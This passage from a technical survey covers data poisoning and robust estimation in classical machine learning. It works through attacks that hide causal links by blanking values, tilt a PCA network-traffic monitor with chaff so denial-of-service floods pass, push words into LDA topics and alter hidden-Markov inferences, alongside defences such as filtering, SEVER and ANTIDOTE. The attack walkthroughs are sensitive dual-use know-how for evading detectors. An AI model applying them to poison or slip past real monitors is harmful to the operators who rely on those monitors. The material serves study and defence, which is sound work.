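Suppose that among 100 patients, 40 smoke and have bronchitis, 40 neither smoke nor have it, 10 only smoke and 10 only have bronchitis. An attacker can hide the link between smoking and bronchitis without falsifying any records by deleting 30 patients from each group of 40. Each of the four groups then has 10 patients, so smoking and bronchitis look completely independent.

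The general method, rejection sampling, works the same way. The attacker chooses a distribution without the unwanted link and keeps each record with a probability proportional to the ratio of its probability in that distribution to its probability in the real one. Koyuncu and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, the attacker's chosen model is a best fit if the analyst fits the most probable model to the remaining data and assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on visible values. The attacker only needs to hide values of the two linked variables and any other parents of the variable the link points to.

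The drawback is that the attacker has to hide a lot of data, 60 patients out of 100 in the example. In a simulated network of six variables and 50,000 records, the attack left both target variables blank in 70% of the records, even though the link was weak. MissDAG, a learning method for incomplete data, lost the link in every run, while MissPC, a version of PC for incomplete data, lost it in only 5% of runs. The attacker had weakened the link just enough to fall below MissDAG's cut-off, and PC can detect weaker links.

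To hide fewer values, the researchers trained a neural network to choose which ones to leave blank in each record. It learns by simulating the analyst's fit and adjusting the gaps until the fit matches the attacker's model. An optional penalty discourages it from leaving too many gaps. In a Bayesian network of three variables, it blanked 27% of all values and removed the target link every time, whichever learning method the analyst used. The same number of gaps placed at random never removed the link.

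They also tested the attack on 853 records of real measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human cells. The attack blanked 13.9% of the values, all in three variables, and removed the target link in 70% to 100% of runs, depending on the learning method and its starting point. Random gaps removed the link in 15% to 50% of runs with MissDAG. They removed it in every run with MissPC, so the attack's 100% success rate with that method is not evidence that it works better than random gaps. The target was a link in a network learned from the complete data, which differed in 12 places from the accepted 17-link network.

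Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, extended the idea to regressions whose analyst drops incomplete records or fills the gaps with averages or predictions. On real datasets, including one of Californian house prices, fewer than 20% of values had to be missing to make a statistically significant coefficient insignificant. In a simulated classification problem, hiding one feature in 8.4% of the records made that feature look irrelevant but lowered accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.1%. They also tested defences that score each record by its value to the model. Other researchers had designed these against injected records, and the defences didn't work here. Nobody had yet designed a defence for this attack.

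An analyst generally can't tell from the data why values are missing. It might be more useful for each source to number its records and sign each one as a whole, so that a field blanked or a record removed after collection could at least be detected. This wouldn't help if the source were the attacker.

### Larger networks and other learning methods

Researchers have tested the attacks that add records, and the detectors built to stop them, on only one invented network with eight variables, using false records they made by hand. Larger experiments have used random corruption instead.

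Li and Ziebart (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Skeleton Learning of Discrete Bayesian Networks*, replaced some records with draws from a mixture of random networks. They scored each method on how well it recovered the links, ignoring direction, where 1 is a perfect score. On 1,000 records from the Chest Clinic network, the score of a method that, like PC, uses independence tests fell from 0.91 to 0.55 when each record had a 20% chance of being replaced.

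The paper's own method predicts each variable from all the others and draws a link where the prediction needs one. It minimises the worst error over all datasets within a certain distance of the real one. On the same test, the main version's score fell only from 0.78 to 0.73, so it was less accurate on clean data and more accurate on corrupted data. It did badly on ALARM, a medical network with 37 variables, scoring 0.48 on clean data and 0.14 with 20% corruption, while the independence-test method fell from 0.85 to 0.55. An ordinary penalised regression, which the new method was meant to improve on, kept a score of 0.66.

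Li and Ziebart prove that their method finds the right links with high probability, given enough records and several conditions on the true network. But the distance in the proof shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records, so the guarantee in effect covers a roughly fixed number of altered records, not a fixed share. It would still be useful against an attacker who can inject only five records if the analyst could check the other conditions, but those depend on the unknown network.

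Their method did well on one network and badly on another. The most recent large comparison, *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern among learning methods tested on 1,200 simulated systems and some real datasets. Their ranking changed substantially from one kind of system to another, and no method was best on all of them. The comparison was not about attackers, but it gives little reason to expect that a defence which works on the Chest Clinic network will work elsewhere.

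*Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (2022) describes an attack on NOTEARS, a method that searches for the best-fitting network by continuous optimisation. The attacker picks a target network and rescales the variables, changing only their units of measurement, until each one varies more than its parents in that network. This steers NOTEARS towards the target. The attacker needs control of the whole dataset, and an analyst can undo the change by scaling every variable to the same variance before fitting.

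*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) describes two variants of PC that are meant to be more robust, conservative PC and majority PC. Before declaring a v-structure, they check several sets of variables that separate the outer pair, whereas PC relies on the first one it finds. This should make the arrows harder to disturb, but it doesn't prevent false links, because both variants find links with the same tests as PC.

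An analyst who knows the links from medical knowledge doesn't have to learn them from suspect data and only has to protect the probabilities in the tables. For this narrower problem, *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) presents a method designed so that its error depends on the share of hostile records, not on the number of variables.

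## Estimating probabilities when a fraction of records is hostile

The defence for a Bayesian network with known links has a proof covering every possible attack on a limited share of the records. The defence builds on a method for a simpler task, estimating the average of records with many variables.

### The ε-corruption model

The proof allows for the adaptive adversary described earlier, who knows the true distribution P and the analyst's method. After N genuine records come in, this attacker reads them all and replaces any εN of them with records of their choice. Unlike an attacker in Huber's model, they can also remove the genuine records that would have balanced the false ones.

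The proof measures the error of the analyst's estimate Q by total variation distance:

d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

If the distance is 0.05, the probability Q gives any event is within five percentage points of the true one. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

No method can push this error far below ε. Suppose a single yes-or-no variable is "yes" half the time, and the attacker changes 10% of the records from "no" to "yes". The data now look exactly like honest data from a population in which 60% of the answers are "yes", so collecting more records doesn't help. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" because no estimate converges on the truth when the share of hostile records is fixed. Even an error of roughly ε is hard to achieve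 when each record has many variables.

### Why one variable at a time is not enough

Suppose each record has d independent variables, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker replaces a random 10% of the records with copies of one false record in which every variable is 1. This raises the mean of each variable by 0.1 and the median by 0.14.

Both errors are small for a single variable, but they add up across variables. The distance between the estimated centre and the true one is the error per variable times √d, where d is the number of variables. With 10,000 variables, the mean is off by 10 and the median by 14. The true total of the variables is usually within a few hundred of zero, while a model built on the medians predicts a total of around 1,400. The total variation distance between that model and the true distribution is almost 1.

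Checking for odd records doesn't help either. About one genuine value in six is above 1, so each value in the false record is ordinary. The record's distance from the centre, √d = 100, is ordinary too, so a sphere rule would not remove it.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) point out in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, also has an error that grows with the square root of the number of variables. The Tukey median (1975) avoids this, but the best known ways of computing it take time exponential in the number of variables. In 2016, two groups independently found the first fast methods whose error grows very slowly with the number of variables or not at all.

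### The filter

The false records in the example look normal one variable at a time, but they all lie in the same direction from the centre. The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues searches for such a direction. When the analyst knows that the genuine variables are uncorrelated with variance 1, it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the records.
2. Find the direction in which the records vary most (the top eigenvector of the matrix) and the variance along it.
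3. If that variance is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the centre along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are clearly more records than a bell curve allows, and remove them.
5. Return to step 1.

In the example, the variance along the worst direction is about 900 instead of 1. The false records are 100 standard deviations out, so the filter can remove them all and keep almost every genuine record.

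A more careful attacker would move the false records closer to the true centre. If a share ε of the records lies at a distance s from it, those records shift the mean by εs and add ε(1 − ε)s² to the variance. Halving s halves the shift in the mean but cuts the extra variance to a quarter, so a small enough shift can go undetected. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) reports that the published code stops filtering when the variance is below 1 + 3ε ln(1/ε), which is 1.69 for ε = 0.1. To stay under that limit, the attacker can place the false records at most about 3 from the centre, which shifts the mean by at most about 0.3.

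The number of variables does not appear in this calculation, so the limit is about 0.3 for ten variables or ten thousand, compared with 10 for the plain mean in the example. Spreading the false records over many directions doesn't help the attacker, because the total shift still points in some direction and the false records must add variance along it.

An attacker who removes genuine records leaves no excess variance for the filter to detect, but removal alone can't do much damage. Deleting the top 10% of records along one direction shifts the mean by about 0.2, regardless of the number of variables.

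Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, proved that the filter's error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), given roughly d/ε² records. The square-root factor is only 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 2.1 at ε = 0.01, so the bound is close to the best possible. If the analyst knows only an upper limit on the genuine data's variance, the guaranteed error is instead proportional to √ε, which is 0.1 at ε = 0.01, compared with about 0.02 for ε√log(1/ε). Also estimating an unknown covariance matrix requires roughly d²/ε² records.

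The analyst must also supply a value for ε, as with TRIM. One option, suggested in the 2016 paper, is to run the filter with a series of guesses and compare the resulting models on spare data. In Anderson and Phillips's tests, setting ε too high did little harm to the best methods.

### What happens with too few records

The first version of the filter had such a strict rule for removing records that it often removed none in realistic tests. For the 2017 paper, the researchers added a search for a cut-off that removes roughly a fraction ε of the records. They tested this version on data with 100 to 400 variables, 1,000 records per variable and 10% false records. Its error nearly matched that of the mean of the genuine records alone, while the errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and RANSAC grew with the number of variables.

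They also used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Plotting each person along the two directions in which the data vary most produces a rough map of Europe. Adding false records ruined the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter removed some genuine people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, and the researchers think any robust method would treat them as outliers. Like TRIM, the filter can remove true records from small groups because they are unusual.

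Few real datasets have 1,000 records per variable. Anderson and Phillips tested the methods with about as many variables as records, and the original filter failed badly. These are the average distances from the true mean for 500 variables and 10% false records:

| Method | 500 records | 200 records |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Original filter | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter with corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |

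The original filter does worse than no defence because chance produces large variances when records are scarce. With n genuine records, the largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))², or 4 when n equals d. The filter stops only when the largest variance falls to 1.69, so it keeps discarding genuine records. Anderson and Phillips added the missing √(d/n) term to the threshold. The corrected filter comes very close to the mean of the genuine records alone, which has a typical error of 1.05 with 500 records and 1.67 with 200.

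Quantum entropy scoring was the most consistent method in the tests. It uses the same corrected threshold but scores each record along all the suspicious directions at once. Taking the median of each variable did considerably worse than either method, and with many false records it seemed to do worse than the plain mean, as in the example above. All these tests assume that the spread of the genuine records is known or easy to estimate. If the analyst underestimates it, even genuine records fail the filter's check, and the filter keeps removing them.

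### SEVER: filtering the gradients

The same test works for regression coefficients as well as averages if the analyst applies it to each record's influence on the fit. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to defend any model fitted by minimising a loss. The analyst fits the model to all the records and computes each record's gradient, the rate at which that record's loss changes as each parameter changes. For a line through the origin with slope b, the gradient is x(bx − y), up to a constant factor.

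The gradients sum to zero at the fitted parameters, so a few false records can move the fitted line away from the one the genuine records would give only if their gradients are large. SEVER finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each record by the square of its gradient's deviation from the average along that direction. It removes some of the highest-scoring records, refits the model, and repeats until the variance is small enough.

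In the five-point regression example, the fitted slope is 0.23. The gradients of the four genuine points are −0.8, −3.1, −6.9 and −12.3, and the gradient of the false point (10,0) is 23.1. The false point's score is 533, and the next highest is 151, for (4,4). SEVER therefore removes the false point first, whereas TRIM and BayesClean both flagged (4,4). High leverage gave the false point a small residual, but the gradient multiplies the residual by x, so the false point still has the largest gradient. SEVER picks its cut-off at random between zero and the highest score, so it would also remove (4,4) about 28% of the time. That does no harm here, because the remaining points give the same line.

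At the parameters SEVER returns, the average gradient over the true distribution is guaranteed to have size at most a constant times σ√ε, where σ² limits the variance of the genuine gradients in any direction. This average gradient would be zero at the best parameters. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, but σ can be large when the genuine records have extreme features or fit the model poorly, and then the bound permits a lot of damage.

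When 1% of the records in the Enron spam data were false, a classifier trained with SEVER had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% with other defences and 3% on clean data. In a regression predicting the activity of drug molecules, with 10% false records, the mean squared error was 1.42 with SEVER, 1.51 to 2.33 with other defences and 1.23 on clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used stealthier attacks, against which SEVER could do worse than no defence.

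### Filling in a network's tables

Applying the filter to a Bayesian network takes some extra work, because each record gives information about only part of the network's tables. A record of a smoker, for example, is no help in estimating how common bronchitis is among non-smokers.

In *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (2018), Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues write all the probabilities in a network's tables as one list of m numbers and turn each record into a vector of the same length. In the Chest Clinic network, m is 18. For a smoker with bronchitis, the entry for bronchitis among smokers is 1. The record has no information about bronchitis among non-smokers, so the analyst fills in that entry with the current estimate, say 0.3. Each record supplies one entry for each of the network's 8 variables, and the other 10 entries are filled in with estimates.

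If the estimates are right, the average of the genuine vectors is the true table, and the entries are uncorrelated with one another because, once a variable's parents are known, its deviation from its expected value is unrelated to the deviations of the variables before it. The filter therefore ignores each entry's own variance and checks for correlations between entries. If it finds a direction with too much correlation, it removes the records furthest out along that direction, recomputes the frequencies and starts again. Otherwise it returns the observed frequencies as the table.

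The guarantee, up to a constant factor, is

d(P, Q) ≤ ε√ln(1/ε) / (αc)

Here α is the probability of the rarest combination of parent values, and every probability in the tables must lie between c and 1 − c. The defence needs about m/ε² records, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even if every record were genuine, an analyst would need about that many in the worst case to reach an error of ε, so the defence requires little extra data.

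Its main drawback was its running time, around Nd²/ε for N records and d variables. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* cuts this to about Nd, roughly the time it takes to read the data. With 61 variables and ε = 0.1, that is about 600 times faster, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also improves the bound by replacing αc with √(αc).

The faster method starts from the observed frequencies and uses an existing robust average to correct them. Each record's vector now holds the differences between the record's values and the current estimates, with zero wherever the record is irrelevant to the probability being estimated. Suppose half the patients smoke, 60% of smokers have bronchitis, and the current estimate is 70%. The average of that entry over genuine records is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7), or −0.05. Dividing by the share of smokers gives −0.1, and adding this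 to the estimate corrects it to 60%. The robust average contains some error, so the method repeats the correction. The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of d.

Cheng and colleagues tested the original filter with 10% false records on random networks with 100 to 1,000 table entries, using 1,000 records per entry. Its error was nearly the same as that of an estimate made from the genuine records alone. They also drew a million records from ALARM, the medical network with 37 variables, after converting it to 61 yes-or-no variables with 820 table entries. The share of false records ranged from 5% to 40%. The filter beat both the undefended estimate and RANSAC, even though the researchers compared RANSAC's 100 attempts with the true network and used the best one.

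Neither ALARM nor the random networks satisfied the proof's assumption about c, so the good results suggest that the filter works on more networks than the proof covers. But the false records in the experiments came from other randomly generated distributions, not from an attacker trying to get past the filter. The proof covers even the cleverest attacker, but only on networks that meet its assumptions, so neither it nor the experiments show how well the filter handles such an attacker on other networks.

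### Rare cases

The Chest Clinic network also violates the assumptions. The variable "either tuberculosis or lung cancer" is certain once the two diseases are known, so its table contains only zeros and ones. That makes c zero and the bound infinite. Even if an analyst computed this variable instead of learning it, α and c would be at most 0.01, because only 1% of patients have visited Asia and only 1% of the others have tuberculosis. With 1% false records and the constant factors left out, the original bound is at least 215 and the newer one at least 2.1. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so neither bound limits the error.

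The requirement on α reflects a real weakness. In a sample of 10,000 records with 100 genuine visitors, 5% of whom have tuberculosis, an attacker who replaces 100 non-visitors with false visitors who have the disease raises the rate among visitors to 52.5%. An attacker who controls as many records as there are genuine records of some group can largely determine the estimates for that group.

This attack changes the distribution very little as measured by total variation distance. The probability that a patient has both visited Asia and caught tuberculosis rises from 0.05% to 1.05%, a change of one percentage point. An analyst who is guaranteed that every event's probability is within one point of the truth could still get the risk for visitors wrong by a factor of ten. The guarantee is much more useful against an indiscriminate attacker than against one who wants to change a single entry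 in a rarely used row of a table.

### When the links are unknown

Cheng and colleagues left the case of unknown links open, and later work suggests that it has no general solution. *Outlier-Robust Learning of Ising Models Under Dobrushin's Condition* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that recovering the links is generally impossible if an attacker can corrupt even a tiny fraction of the records. Two networks with different links can be so close in total variation distance that a few false records make data from one look like data from the other.

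Their own method avoids the problem by estimating the distribution without first deciding which links exist. It applies to Ising models, undirected networks in which every variable is +1 or −1 and a number θᵢⱼ measures how strongly variables i and j tend to agree. The probability of a record x is proportional to

exp(½ Σ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ θᵢxᵢ)

Dobrushin's condition requires the links to be weak. For each variable, the absolute values of its θᵢⱼ must sum to less than 1 by some fixed margin. If the condition holds and the θᵢ are all zero, the method estimates both the distribution and the θᵢⱼ with an error of about ε log(1/ε), using roughly d²/ε² records. An analyst could then trust a link whose estimated strength is well above that error. The attacker might have created a weaker one, and a real link of that strength might be missing from the estimate. If some θᵢ are non-zero, the method still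 estimates the distribution accurately under stricter conditions, but its estimates of individual link strengths may be wrong.

Researchers have since used robust averages to learn other kinds of network. *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (2026) uses robust estimates of means and variances to learn an undirected network from a single sequence of observations in which the variables update one at a time. The guarantee for the variance estimate holds even if the attacker knows the whole sequence in advance, but the guarantee for the mean estimate requires false values to depend only on earlier values.

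Methods like PC find links by testing for independence, so they can fail when injected records change a test's result. *Learning Bayesian and Markov Networks with an Unreliable Oracle* (Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma, 2026) examines how many wrong results such a method can tolerate if it must always find the right structure. For Bayesian networks, it can tolerate none, even with strong restrictions on how complicated the network can be. This is a worst-case result, so a wrong result may do no harm in a particular network, but an attacker can look for a test where it does, and a handful of records can be enough to flip that test. Undirected networks can tolerate far more wrong results. If only a few separate paths connect any two variables, the correct structure can remain identifiable even when the number of wrong results grows exponentially with the number of variables.

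## Models fitted without labels: traffic monitoring, topics and hidden states

Some models, such as those of normal network traffic or of the themes in a set of documents, learn what typical data look like without labelled examples. They usually have no error rate that would reveal poisoning.

### How a network monitor decides what is normal

Operators of large networks want to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. They can easily measure the total traffic on each link, but every link carries many flows (a flow is all the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another), so an attack along one flow can be hard to see in the total. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a popular monitor for this problem, and how to poison it, in *ANTIDOTE*. Their data came from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 nodes, 144 flows and 54 links. Each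 record lists the traffic on each of the 54 links during five minutes, so a week gives 2,016 records.

The monitor relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions capture most of the variation in Abilene's 54 numbers. The monitor treats everything that lies along these four directions as normal, and they span what it calls the normal subspace. For a new record y, it computes the part left over,

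r = (I − VVᵀ)(y − μ)

where μ is the average record, I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are the four directions. It raises an alarm if the squared length of this residual exceeds a threshold, which it sets from the spread of the residuals in the training data. Every week it learns μ, V and the threshold again from the previous week's records, leaving out any that it flagged.

### Tilting the normal subspace

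An attacker who plans to flood a flow can prepare by sending extra traffic, known as chaff, along the same flow while the monitor is learning. To do this, the attacker must control a router or some customers' computers at the node where the flow begins. Rubinstein and colleagues assume that the attacker can't delay other people's traffic or falsify the measurements.

The attacker can't inject records either, because each record covers a slice of time. Instead, they send extra traffic, called chaff, which raises some of the numbers in many existing records. It therefore makes more sense to define the attacker's limit as the volume of chaff than as the number of false records.

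PCA finds directions with high variance. Irregular chaff adds variance, while a constant stream would only raise the average. Suppose two network links each carry about 100 units of traffic, and their volumes rise and fall together. Plotted against each other, the two volumes form a narrow cloud along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 10 along it and 1 across it. The monitor keeps one direction, the diagonal, and raises an alarm when a residual exceeds three standard deviations. An attack that uses only the second link leaves 71% of its volume in the residual, so the monitor detects anything above about 4 units.

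Now the attacker adds either 20 units or nothing to the second link, at random with equal probability, in each time slot of the training week. This raises the link's average traffic by 10%. The main direction tilts from 45 degrees to 68, towards the second link, and an attack now leaves only 38% of its volume in the residual. Because the chaff doesn't fit along any single direction, the ordinary residuals grow, and the alarm threshold rises from 3 to about 16.5. The learned average for the link is also 10 units too high. Once the chaff stops, the attacker can send about 53 units without setting off the alarm, over ten times as much as before. In this small example, the higher threshold helps the attacker more than the tilt does.

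Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The least informed attacker adds chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker sees the current traffic on the link where the flow enters and adds chaff only when that traffic is above average, with larger additions when traffic is higher. This produces more variance for the same volume of chaff. If traffic alternates between 90 and 110 units, its variance is 100. Adding 20 units in a random half of the slots raises the variance to 200, while adding them only in the busy slots raises it to 400.

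A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody is likely to have these powers, but the researchers wanted to find the limits of the attack. They looked for the chaff that would let the largest possible flood pass the residual test later, given a cap on total chaff. This optimisation problem was too hard to solve exactly, so they solved a simplified version. The solution put all the chaff on the links of the target flow, even though the largest flows dominate the main directions.

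### How many attacks the monitor missed

The researchers poisoned one week of real Abilene traffic, trained the monitor on it, and simulated an attack on every flow in every five-minute slot of the following week. Without chaff, the monitor missed 3.67% of the attacks. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the monitor missed 28% of attacks if the attacker was locally informed and 38% if globally informed. When the increase was 30%, it missed more than 90% of the globally informed attacker's attacks.

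Smaller amounts of added traffic also helped the attacker. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) summarised an earlier version of the experiment in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, where adding 4% more traffic doubled the share of missed attacks from 4% to 8%. They also found that keeping more than four directions did not improve detection, which makes sense because a larger normal subspace leaves less room for residuals.

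With 20% more traffic from the locally informed attacker, the monitor did little better than guessing at any alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold could catch more attacks, but it would also cause more false alarms.

These rates are averages over single five-minute slots. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails can try again, although each failure presumably alerts the operator. A flood lasting an hour would have to pass twelve tests in a row, so the chance of hiding a long attack could be well below 28%. The researchers chose the two weeks in which the unpoisoned monitor missed the fewest attacks, so its results look better than they would in an ordinary week.

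### Poisoning a little more each week

Weekly retraining lets the monitor keep up with real changes in traffic, but it also lets an attacker poison it gradually. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call the Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and increases the amount each week. Each week's monitor filters the records used to train the next one, so a monitor trained on some chaff lets slightly more into the next training set.

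When the attacker increased the average traffic on the target links by 5% a week, the monitor missed 50% of attacks after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The monitor rejected only about 5% of the chaff when weekly growth was 5% or less. At 15% growth it rejected more at first, but its rejection rate fell to the same level after a month.

Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% over three weeks. The researchers needed an increase of roughly 18% to reach the same 50% in a single week, so the slow attack ends at about the same volume. Its main advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before.

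The comparison is rough, because Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on simulated traffic. Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that PCA did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. The simulated weeks all followed the same pattern, which they describe as an easy case that PCA should handle. They are right that failure on an easy case matters, but for an operator whose traffic changes as much as Abilene's, PCA's inconsistency may be a bigger problem than poisoning.

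A detector's vulnerability to poisoning depends heavily on how quickly it forgets old data. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes a simpler detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius R around the average of past records and flags anything outside it. An attacker who knows the centre can keep adding records just inside the edge, on the side nearest to what they eventually want the detector to accept.

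Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 genuine records and no more arrive. If it keeps every record, each false one moves the centre by R divided by the number of records so far, so the steps shrink. Moving the centre by R takes about 1,700 false records, and moving it by 3R takes about 19,000. If each new record instead replaces a randomly chosen old one, the steps stay at R/1,000 on average, and 3,000 false records are enough to move it by 3R. The PCA monitor discards old records even faster, keeping nothing older than a week. *ANTIDOTE* gives no proved limit on the damage to that monitor, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives an optimal attack on detectors that track a moving centre, with bounds on its effectiveness.

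### Replacing the variance and the threshold

ANTIDOTE is also the name of the replacement monitor that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed. It still looks for the directions in which traffic is most spread out, but it measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the variance:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |xᵢ − median of x|

The factor 1.486 makes the MAD equal the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. No simple formula gives the direction with the largest MAD, so the monitor uses an existing search method, PCA-GRID. The method starts from the best direction so far, tests a grid of angles between that direction and each link's axis, keeps any improvement, and repeats with a finer grid. After finding one direction, it removes the variation along that direction from the data and searches for the next. The method also measures deviations from the geometric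 median instead of the mean.

ANTIDOTE also changes the alarm threshold. The original threshold is calculated for normally distributed residuals, but real residuals include more extreme values. With PCA-GRID, the original threshold would have been far too low and flagged a lot of normal traffic. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails, to the squared residuals. It sets the distribution's centre and width using the median and the MAD, so a few large residuals can't raise the threshold much.

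PCA and ANTIDOTE performed about equally well on clean data. Nelson reports that when the locally informed attacker added 10% more traffic, PCA became much worse at telling attacks from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse. Even without chaff, PCA was weak on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, because its normal subspace lay so close to them that extra traffic there left little residual. PCA-GRID left large residuals on almost every flow, though both methods were somewhat weak on one flow at Washington.

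The MAD's protection depends on how the attacker spreads the chaff. Suppose traffic on a link has a standard deviation of 10, and the attacker can add an average of 10 units per slot. Adding 100 units in one slot out of ten raises the standard deviation to 32 but the MAD only to about 11.5. Adding 20 units in half the slots raises the standard deviation to 14 and the MAD to nearly 16. The MAD is no better in that case because the median's high breakdown point is of little use when the attacker can alter half the records.

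The locally informed attacker puts most of the chaff into the busiest slots, which is probably closer to the first pattern. This makes sense against a monitor based on variance, but an attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would have reason to spread the chaff more evenly and accept a smaller effect.

### Putting a word into a topic

Topic models summarise collections of documents too large to read. In the most common one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a probability distribution over words. A health topic might give "patient" a probability of 2% and "hospital" 1.5%. Each document is a mixture of topics. To produce each word, the model draws a topic from the document's mixture, then a word from that topic. The analyst supplies only the word counts and the number of topics, and usually interprets each topic by reading its most probable words.

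Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, asked how an attacker could change a collection of documents as little as possible and still make LDA produce the topics the attacker wants the analyst to see. They treated this as a two-level problem like the one for regressions.

LDA's exact posterior is too hard to compute, so analysts often use a variational fit, which looks for the closest match among simpler distributions. Let m(d,w) be the number of times word w occurs in document d, and let s(d,w,k) be the share of those occurrences that the fit credits to topic k. At the best match, three sets of equations hold together:

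s(d,w,k) ∝ exp[ψ(g(d,k)) + ψ(h(k,w)) − ψ(H(k))]

g(d,k) = a + Σ m(d,w) s(d,w,k), summed over words

h(k,w) = b + Σ m(d,w) s(d,w,k), summed over documents

Here a and b come from the priors, H(k) is the sum of h(k,w) over all words, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. Roughly, the first equation credits a word to a topic if the topic is prominent in the document and the word is common in the topic. The second adds up each topic's credit within a document, and the third each word's credit within a topic. The estimated probability of word w in topic k is h(k,w)/H(k).

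The attacker changes the counts m. Since every quantity in the equations depends on the others, changing one count shifts all of them a little. If v stands for all the fitted quantities and F(v, m) = 0 for the three sets of equations, then

dv/dm = −(∂F/∂v)⁻¹ ∂F/∂m

Mei and Zhu call v an implicit function of the data. These equations serve the same purpose as the condition that the loss has zero slope in attacks on regressions. As in those attacks, the attacker follows the derivative step by step and may stop at a local optimum.

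For example, suppose an analyst fits a ten-topic model to a collection of 100,000 words, and the model assigns 10,000 of them to a health topic. The topic's tenth most common word occurs 100 times in it, and "fraud" occurs 20 times. To get "fraud" into the top ten, an attacker needs the model to assign 81 more occurrences to the topic. This takes 90 added copies of "fraud", fewer than one per thousand words of the collection, if the attacker puts them in documents where the model would assign 90% of them to health, but 810 copies in documents where it would assign only 10%.

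Fitting the model then amplifies the attack's effect. Suppose a genuine document is half about health and half about finance, and "fraud" was equally common in both topics before the attack. The model would have attributed half of the word's occurrences in that document to each topic. After the attack, "fraud" is five times as common in the health topic as in the finance topic, so the model attributes about 83% of them to health. The attacker may therefore need fewer than 90 words. The derivative accounts for this feedback, which an attacker who simply counted words would miss.

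If the attacker adds one word to each of 90 documents, no single document looks strange. The analyst can check how well the model predicts documents left out of the fitting, but 90 words in 100,000 would barely affect that score. If a word surprises the analyst, reading some of the passages that contain it would be a better check.

The attack treats counts as continuous, just as the gradient attacks treat yes-or-no columns, so the attacker has to round the changes. The equations can also have several solutions, and which one the analyst reaches depends on where the fit starts. The derivative describes only the solution the attacker is working from, so an attacker who doesn't know the analyst's starting point may prepare changes for one set of topics when the analyst gets another.

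### Changing which hidden states an analyst infers

An attacker could also leave the topics alone and edit one new document so that a trained model assigns it to different topics. This is evasion, as is the main attack on hidden Markov models.

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations that depend on a state the analyst can't see. For example, a machine may be working or faulty, and a sensor gives a normal or high reading every hour. The model's parameters are the probabilities of starting in each state, of moving from one state to the next, and of getting each reading in each state. Given a sequence of readings, the analyst may want to know the current state (filtering), the state at some earlier time (smoothing), or the most likely sequence of states (decoding).

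Suppose the machine has a 5% chance of being faulty at the start. A working machine becomes faulty with a probability of 5% an hour, and a faulty one recovers with a probability of 10%. Readings are high 10% of the time when the machine is working and 80% of the time when it is faulty. After three high readings, the analyst should be 95% sure that the machine is faulty. An attacker who can change one reading to normal gets these results:

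| Reading changed | Probability that the machine is now faulty |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| First | 80% |
| Second | 53% |
| Third | 35% |

When sequences are longer and each reading can take more values, the attacker can't try every sequence. Twenty readings with five possible values each allow about 95 trillion.

Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, studied an attacker who sees a complete sequence and decides which observations to replace before the analyst uses it. The attacker knows that the analyst uses a hidden Markov model but not its exact probabilities, so they put a distribution over each one. Any attempted replacement may fail. The attacker maximises the expected value of

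w₁ × (benefit from the analyst's conclusion) − w₂ × (cost of the changes)

averaged over everything they are unsure of. The cost can reflect the risk of discovery. Caballero and colleagues set up versions of this problem for filtering, smoothing and decoding, and developed three approximate ways to solve it. Those methods trade the quality of the attack against computing time. They also attacked a model that labels words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on.

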